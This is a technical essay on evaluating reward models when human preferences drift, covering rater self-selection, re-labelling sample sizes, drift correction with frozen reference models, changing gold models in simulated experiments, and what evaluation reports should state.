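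The ranking of reward models can reverse in the same way. A reward model that always prefers A's answers would score 55.8% on the first pool's votes, and one that always prefers B's would score 44.2%. On the second pool's votes, they would score 49.2% and 50.8%.

The 11-point gap between the groups may exist because people chose the assistant that already suited them, so it does not prove that either assistant influenced anyone. Tastes differ enough to make this likely. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* estimates that 46% of users dislike emoji and that 42% prefer an answer without a table, although the average user slightly prefers one with a table. An assistant that avoids emoji could attract people who already dislike them.

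### Measuring the effect of exposure

Random assignment can separate influence from this kind of self-selection. A full check would work like this:

1. Before collecting any votes, ask raters which assistants they use, how often and for how long.
2. Choose a fixed set of response pairs, hide the names of the models, and have all raters judge them with the same instructions and screen layout.
3. Compare the verdicts of A's users and B's users on these pairs. If they hardly differ, the mix of users will have little effect on the ranking.
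4. If they do differ, recruit people who have no strong habit and randomly assign them to use A or B for several weeks. Have them judge comparable sets of pairs before and after.

Suppose both assigned groups prefer A's answers 52% of the time at the start. A month later, the figure is 54% in the group that used A and 51% in the group that used B, so the assigned assistant accounts for a difference of 3 points. If longer use has the same effect, self-selection accounts for about 8 of the 11 points between existing users. But the effect could grow or fade over years.

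Comparing the two groups over the same period also cancels out changes that affect everyone, such as the rising standards on Chatbot Arena. The evaluator should analyze people in their assigned groups even if some of them go back to their old assistant, because dropping them would reintroduce self-selection. Keeping them does make the effect look smaller than it is.

The survey in the third step needs only about 320 people in each group, with one vote per person, for an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference. Detecting a 3-point difference between the assigned groups takes about 4,350 people in each. Fewer people would be needed if each judged many pairs, although 20 votes from one person provide less information than 20 votes from different people. The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that a month of assigned use is feasible with about 2,000 people. In a separate study they ran,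 a single session had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, so a few minutes of exposure may be too little.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports both halves of this design as separate studies. In one, people used an assigned chatbot for three weeks. In the other, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, labelled only as Models A, B and C, and chose a favorite. Giving people this choice right after the three-week study would test whether using one style for that long changes which style they choose.

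Even when names are hidden, raters who regularly use assistant A can still recognize its answers and vote for them out of loyalty. To test this, the evaluator can include answers from other models that share A's style. If A's users also favor these, they have probably come to like the style. If they favor only A's own answers, recognition is a more likely explanation.

### When influence is learning

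An assistant's influence can improve raters' judgment. People who use an assistant every day may learn which answers hold up and which only sound convincing. If so, discounting their votes because of that influence would give less weight to the best-informed raters.

Questions with known answers can partly test whether the models influenced the raters. Suppose the people assigned to A and those assigned to B both catch 60% of A's wrong answers at the start. If A's users later catch 70% while B's users still catch 60%, using A has taught its users to spot its mistakes. If A's users instead catch only 50%, they have come to trust it too much. In both cases, A's users might also have come to prefer its answers more often overall, so the change in win rate alone can't distinguish learning from misplaced trust.

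Matters of taste have no correct answers to check against. If a month with A makes people prefer short answers, the experiment can show that A caused the change and how large it is, but not whether it is an improvement. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their formal examples, where changing the story attached to identical numbers can make the same influence seem welcome or sinister.

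They propose a cautious test, which accepts a policy only if every reward function a person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. They admit that doing nothing is often the only policy that passes. Evaluators can use a milder version by checking whether A's users and B's users prefer the same response in a pair. If they do, the label doesn't depend on which group's taste is legitimate. For the remaining pairs, someone has to decide whose preference should count, because collecting more votes won't settle that.

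How a preference changed can still matter to that decision. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish truthful calibration from manipulation by whether the behavior people saw was representative of what the system does. An evaluator can apply this to the trial by checking a random sample of participants' conversations with their assigned assistant. If assistant A's wrong answers were worded as confidently as its correct ones and it rarely corrected them, its users' growing trust is weak evidence that its answers are good.

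## How to refresh, re-anchor or vary the reference

An evaluator who doubts a fixed reference can re-label some of its pairs, add newer responses, use unchanged models to correct for drift, or repeat a simulated experiment with other gold models. Each method fixes a different problem, and some introduce new ones.

### Re-labelling a sample

The cheapest way to find out how many labels have changed is to have people judge a random sample of the pairs again. To estimate a share p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs N pairs:

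N = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a share of 10% and a margin of 3 points, N is about 385. Estimating the noise requires two groups of raters, which brings the total to 770 judgments. At three minutes per judgment and the $12 an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid, the total cost would be about $460. Expert raters would cost several times as much.

The 3-point margin applies only to the raw rate of disagreement. In the earlier example, 26% disagreement with 20% noise meant that 10% of preferences had reversed. The disagreement and noise rates are both uncertain, and the formula magnifies their errors. With 385 pairs and independent errors, the margin on the 10% estimate is about 9 points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 3,500 pairs, or about 12,000 with the 32% retest noise from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 together contain just over half that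 many items.

A sample of 385 can therefore reveal widespread staleness but can't measure it precisely. The same judgments are more useful for comparing reward models. If two models rank a fifth of the pairs differently, the sample measures the gap between their scores to within about 4.5 points. If a developer's preferred model leads by 8 points on the old labels and by 7 on the new ones, the developer doesn't need to worry about stale labels for that choice.

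A change in how the evaluator recruits or screens raters can look like a change in preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, which reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any annotators would flip some close majorities, so inconsistency may not explain the whole figure. Still, an evaluator who screens new raters more strictly than the original ones could find a similar share of "stale" labels even if preferences had not changed.

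Ghafouri and colleagues say that checking a dataset's labels requires items repeated across sessions, equivalent items worded differently, random presentation order, and records of which annotator gave each answer. These are easy to include in a re-labelling round but usually impossible to reconstruct later.

### Adding new responses without losing old mistakes

Re-labelling a benchmark keeps its old responses. Those can be replaced with responses from the current policy, but responses from a better policy can make the benchmark a worse test of reward models.

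In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) studied verifiers, models that check whether a response meets a particular requirement. In one task, a response to a school mathematics problem succeeds if it gives the right answer in a box. They measured how often the format verifier scored a successful response above a failed one, where guessing gives 0.5.

Some failed responses have no box, while others have a box around a wrong answer. A format verifier should catch the missing boxes but has no reason to score a boxed wrong answer below a boxed right one. If q is the share of failures that are correctly formatted, a perfect format verifier scores:

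Score = 1 − q/2

Training the policy raised q from 16% to 96% because the policy learned to use the box but still made mathematical mistakes. A perfect verifier's score would fall from 0.92 to 0.52. The actual verifier's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it still recognized missing boxes with 99.5% accuracy.

A developer who sees this drop may retrain the verifier on the policy's latest responses, hardly any of which are missing a box. In an experiment on an electrocardiogram benchmark, retraining on fresh responses labelled by overall success made the verifier worse at its own task in every paired comparison, and the responses it then selected broke more constraints. Keeping examples of the older failures in the training data prevented the damage.

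These results concern verifiers for a single requirement, judged by overall success. Most reward models are meant to predict overall preference, so the misleading score doesn't carry over to them directly. The loss of old mistakes does carry over, because a test made only of the current policy's responses stops checking for errors that this policy no longer makes but the next one may make again.

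The experiment by Wolf and colleagues also supported keeping old pairs, since using all of them worked better than sampling from each round to keep the dataset the same size. But the old labels stayed correct because the gold model never changed. When preferences may have changed, the evaluator should keep the old responses and have people judge them again. Reporting scores separately for old failures and new responses also helps keep a change in the mix from looking like a change in the reward model.

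### Re-anchoring with frozen reference pairs

Verdicts such as "both are bad" drift as people become harder to satisfy. An evaluator can measure this drift on models that haven't changed and subtract it, instead of collecting all the verdicts again.

Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen frozen models, each with at least 10,000 Chatbot Arena votes over at least four months. For each model, they did the following:

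1. They set aside every pair that included the model.
2. On the remaining frozen pairs, they estimated how much the share of "both are bad" votes differed from month to month, comparing each pair only with itself.
3. They subtracted these monthly effects from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.
4. They measured whatever trend was left.

Before the correction, the share of "both are bad" votes on each model's own pairs rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of the 18 models. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. This result isn't circular, because each model's correction used only other models' pairs.

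Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's comparisons in January and 24% in June, while the monthly effects from the reference pairs rise by 7.5 points. Subtracting that rise gives a corrected June figure of 16.5%, so only 1.5 of the 9 points are specific to this model. A provider who read the full rise as a decline in quality would be mostly wrong.

The correction removes only drift that the references share. If people grow tired of one model's emoji, comparisons between models that don't use emoji will not show the change. After the correction, three of the eighteen models still had a significant upward trend and one had a significant downward trend, so the references did not capture all of the drift. The correction can also add an error if the reference models become unpopular for reasons specific to them, so a varied set is safer than a single pair.

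Re-anchoring also does little for ordinary preference labels. These labels flip when a change affects one answer more than the other, and applying the same correction to both answers cannot remove that difference.

Using old models as references requires continually collecting votes on them. When the measured share is near 20%, measuring its change between two months to within 2 percentage points takes about 3,000 reference votes in each month. The real margin is wider because events in a given week shift many votes together, as Chen and colleagues found. References also become less informative with age. Once voters reject nearly everything a 2023 model writes, its rejection rate can hardly rise, so the evaluator should add newer frozen models while the old ones are still informative.

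Frozen models still answer new prompts each month, so Chen and colleagues suggest fixed prompts with stored answers as a stricter anchor. They also recommend asking voters separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. The acceptability question would keep changes in standards out of the preference labels.

### Repeating an experiment under several gold models

A simulated experiment with one gold model shows what happens under that model's preferences. Repeating it with gold models trained from different base models and on different data shows which conclusions depend on the choice of gold model.

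A quick way to vary the gold model is to keep the trained policies and score their saved responses with other gold models. This can expose a result that depends on which gold model scores the responses, but the proxies were still trained on the first gold model's labels. A full repeat needs new labels, proxies and optimization for each gold model. At the scale of the largest best-of-n experiment by Coste and colleagues, this would take about 2,100 GPU-hours for three gold models.

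Rotating the gold role among reward models, as Wen and colleagues did with ten, takes less compute because it needs only one policy per reward model for each optimization method, however many of the models serve as the gold. But the proxies in a rotation don't learn from the gold's labels, so the design doesn't reproduce how a real reward model learns from people.

A few gold models can agree by chance, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If independent gold models chose between two methods at random, all three of three would agree 25% of the time, and all five of five 6% of the time. Agreement among gold models from one family is weaker still as evidence, because they may share the same error.

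The experimenter should report the result for each gold reward, not just the average. Overoptimization may occur under every gold reward while the best number of samples varies tenfold between them. Averaging the curves would then produce a single peak that might not match any of them.

Researchers can also vary the standard gradually. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains models on labels that emphasize fear in a text, then shifts the evaluation step by step towards anger. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) does best near the original preference, while two more robust versions hold up better as the preference shifts. Using this design with gold models would show how far preferences can shift before the ranking of two methods reverses.

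### Letting the gold model change

Using several gold models shows how results depend on the choice of standard, but the standard still stays fixed within each run. The best-of-n curve from the earlier example shows how a change in the standard could affect results. Its gold score, R = d(1 − 0.2d), where d is the square root of the KL distance, peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5.

Suppose people come to dislike something that optimization steadily adds, such as length. The new gold keeps 0.8 of the old score and subtracts 0.2 for each unit of d:

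New R = 0.8 × d(1 − 0.2d) − 0.2d = 0.6d − 0.16d²

The new peak is at d = 0.6/0.32 = 1.875, and its height is 0.56.

| Samples per prompt | d | Old gold score | New gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 90 | 1.875 | 1.17 | 0.56 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 0.30 |

The best number of samples falls from about 1,400 to about 90. A developer who keeps using 1,400 gets a score of 0.50 and could gain only 0.06 by moving to the new peak. Most of the lost score is out of reach for this proxy wherever the developer stops, because the proxy is still searching for what people used to like. Recovering more would take a proxy trained on new labels. (Comparing the heights assumes that both gold models use the same scale. The positions of the peaks do not depend on that.)

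The damage grows quickly with the size of the change. If the new gold subtracted 0.6 per unit of d, the policy at the old peak would score −0.5, which is worse than no optimization.

In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) ran training experiments in which the source of the preference labels changed partway through. They assigned each of 10,000 preference pairs a time step from 1 to 100. One public reward model, PairRM, labelled the pairs from before a change point, and another, ArmoRM, labelled the rest. The change point was step 51, 66 or 81, and the test used ArmoRM's preferences at step 101.

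Their method, non-stationary DPO, gives older pairs less weight. With the current time written as T, a pair from time t has the weight:

Weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

With γ = 0.95, a pair's weight halves about every 13.5 steps, and a pair 50 steps older than the newest has about 8% of the newest pair's weight. Over all 100 steps, the weights add up to about 20 steps of full-weight data.

When the change in preferences was large and recent, non-stationary DPO predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary methods. It matched ordinary DPO when preferences had not changed, so the discounting did no visible harm there. Simply adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

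The changes in this experiment were drastic, though. The two reward models disagreed on between 50% and 100% of the training pairs, and the method had little advantage when they disagreed on 70% or less. The experiment is good evidence that discounting helps after an upheaval, but weak evidence that it would help if a tenth of the labels had gone stale. In another test, the preference moved gradually from helpfulness to safety, and discounting improved accuracy by over 10 points. (The printed formula for the gradual blend runs backwards, presumably by mistake, so anyone repeating the test should check the code.)

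*Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, a 2026 study of sequential DPO, trains a model on one preference objective and then on another, in four settings. After each stage, it tests the model on all the objectives. The same tests would be useful in any changing-gold experiment, because they also show how much worse the model does by the old standard after adapting to the new preference.

Both studies test models trained directly on preference pairs, and neither traces how the peak of an overoptimization curve moves when the gold reward model changes. The four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues could be adapted to do this by using one gold model for the first two rounds and another for the last two. The experimenter would compare three ways of training the later proxies: on all pairs with their original labels, on new pairs only, and on all pairs after the new gold model has re-labelled the old ones.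 If both gold models scored every policy, the three versions would take about 210 GPU-hours at the original scale. The third version would show whether asking people to re-label old pairs is worth the expense.

The weakness of such an experiment is that its designer invents the change, but human data can make the change more realistic. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people rated everyday preferences in seven surveys over 13 weeks, including preferences they expected a planned event to affect. Of 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5% came with large changes in at least two of six related preferences. The researchers therefore gave each life event in their simulated users' histories a 15% chance of changing preferences. The 17.5% may include retest noise, and the preferences concern matters such as food and work, so the rate for judgments of chatbot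 answers could be quite different.

The resulting benchmark has a reference that changes by design. Each of its 4,245 questions asks which of five responses suits a user now, after a six-month history. When a preference has changed, one wrong option matches the old preference. All 25 models tested chose that option more often than they would have if their mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong options, and the best model answered only 52.8% of the questions correctly. The researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, so the low scores partly reflect that selection. The models' wrong answers are more informative than their scores, because they help distinguish a model that relies on outdated preferences from one that is generally inaccurate.

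### The case for keeping the reference fixed

All these remedies make scores harder to compare over time. If a reward model scored 70% on a benchmark in 2025 and its successor scores 75% on the same items in 2026, the second model is better at that test. If the benchmark changed in between, the 5-point gain could come from the new items. The evaluator can run the old model on the new version, unless the developer has withdrawn that model.

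A fixed reference also lets other researchers reproduce a result exactly, and running it again costs almost nothing. But Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, argue that fixed benchmarks quickly become outdated and that human evaluation can't keep pace with models that improve themselves. They list fourteen benchmarks designed to change, thirteen of them with live updates. These draw on sources such as news, Wikipedia, research papers and code, where a program can often find or generate a new question with a known answer. LiveBench, for instance, uses recent news and papers. Refreshing human preferences is much harder to automate than refreshing facts, because no such source shows which of two condolence letters, for example, people now prefer.

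The strongest reason to keep old labels is that new models cannot influence them. If users come to like the style of an assistant released in 2026 from using it, votes collected in 2027 may favor that style. Votes from 2024 may be out of date, but they show what people preferred before the assistant existed, and no later experiment can collect that information.

This protection covers only the labels. A public test is still open to contamination and metric capture, so part of a fixed set should stay private.

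### A dated fixed set beside a refreshed one

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting two measures side by side, one with a fixed standard and one with a current standard. They point out that an evaluator shouldn't remove all drift, because a measure of current satisfaction ought to fall if users now need more from an assistant.

For a reward model, this could work as follows:

1. Keep a fixed set with its prompts, responses, labels and collection date. Correct clear errors only in a new numbered version, and keep the old version available.
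2. Every six months, collect about 400 new pairs. Take most of the responses from the current policy and the rest from failures of earlier policies.
3. In the same round, have the same raters judge 385 pairs from the fixed set again.
4. Report the scores on the original labels, the re-judged pairs and the new pairs separately.

A round takes about 2,000 judgments, with three raters for each new pair and two for each old one. That is about a sixth of the votes that Frick and colleagues used to rank nine trained policies. The re-judged pairs link the other two sets, so the evaluator can distinguish the effect of changed preferences from the effect of new material, as in the earlier comparison of old and new labels.

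With a set of 400 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so small changes between rounds mean little. A developer with several scores may also be tempted to publish the most flattering one, so it should decide beforehand which score to use for each question. For example, it could use the fixed set to measure progress over several years and the refreshed pairs to choose the next reward model.

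### Which preference should count

New labels show that people's judgments have changed, but not whether an AI system should follow the change. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as a judgment that matures with experience and reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or inattention. An AI system should adapt to legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones.

The distinction is hard to apply because, as the kidney study showed, evaluators can't tell from choices alone which kind of change has occurred. Discounting old pairs, as Son and colleagues do, makes sense after a legitimate change, but if the raters were only tired, it discounts the better labels. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Reasons are imperfect evidence too, since people can confidently explain choices they never made,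 but a rater who mentions a new fact or a bad experience gives an evaluator something to check.

In some cases there may be no preference to track. Ghafouri and colleagues use the term "non-attitudes" for answers people give only because someone asked. They recommend excluding such answers or giving them less weight, since neither the old verdict nor the new one carries information. They also warn that consistency doesn't guarantee validity. If a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", their answers will be consistent but will measure something other than what the researchers intended.

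Stability over time is one proposed sign of a genuine preference. Testing for it over years would exclude everyone who had changed their mind for a good reason. It is safer to test over a few days, when a lasting change is less likely.

A third candidate is the considered preference, the judgment people make once they know how things turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, a 2026 paper on long-term alignment, argues that immediate judgments can mislead when an answer's consequences come later. Someone may prefer the more encouraging of two business plans today and the more cautious one after a year of trading. For advice like this, the later judgment seems the better standard, although it also reflects luck, because good advice can turn out badly.

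Collecting considered verdicts takes time, and many people drop out. Even in the two-week kidney study, only 132 of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions. The people who finish may also differ from those who drop out.

The purpose of the evaluation can sometimes determine which preferences to use. A developer choosing a reward model for a product released next month has good reason to use the current preferences of its intended users, while a historian of AI progress needs the old ones. Even current preferences can become outdated, because people will use the product after the labels are collected. When old, new and considered verdicts favor different reward models, the evaluator has to choose which verdicts to use and explain why.

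### What an evaluation report should state

- When people or models produced the labels, who they were, and what instructions and screening rules applied. For labels copied from an older dataset, give the original date.
- Which models wrote the responses, and which candidates are related to a model that wrote responses, decided labels or supplied training data.
- How often raters repeat their own verdicts, and over what interval.
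- When anyone last re-labelled a sample, how many pairs it contained, and what share of preferences had changed after subtracting noise. If nobody has done this, say so.
- The scores on fixed and refreshed items separately, with margins of error.
- For a simulated experiment, every gold model used, how well each agrees with people, and which conclusions held under all of them.
- Whose preferences the evaluation treats as correct, from what date, and why.
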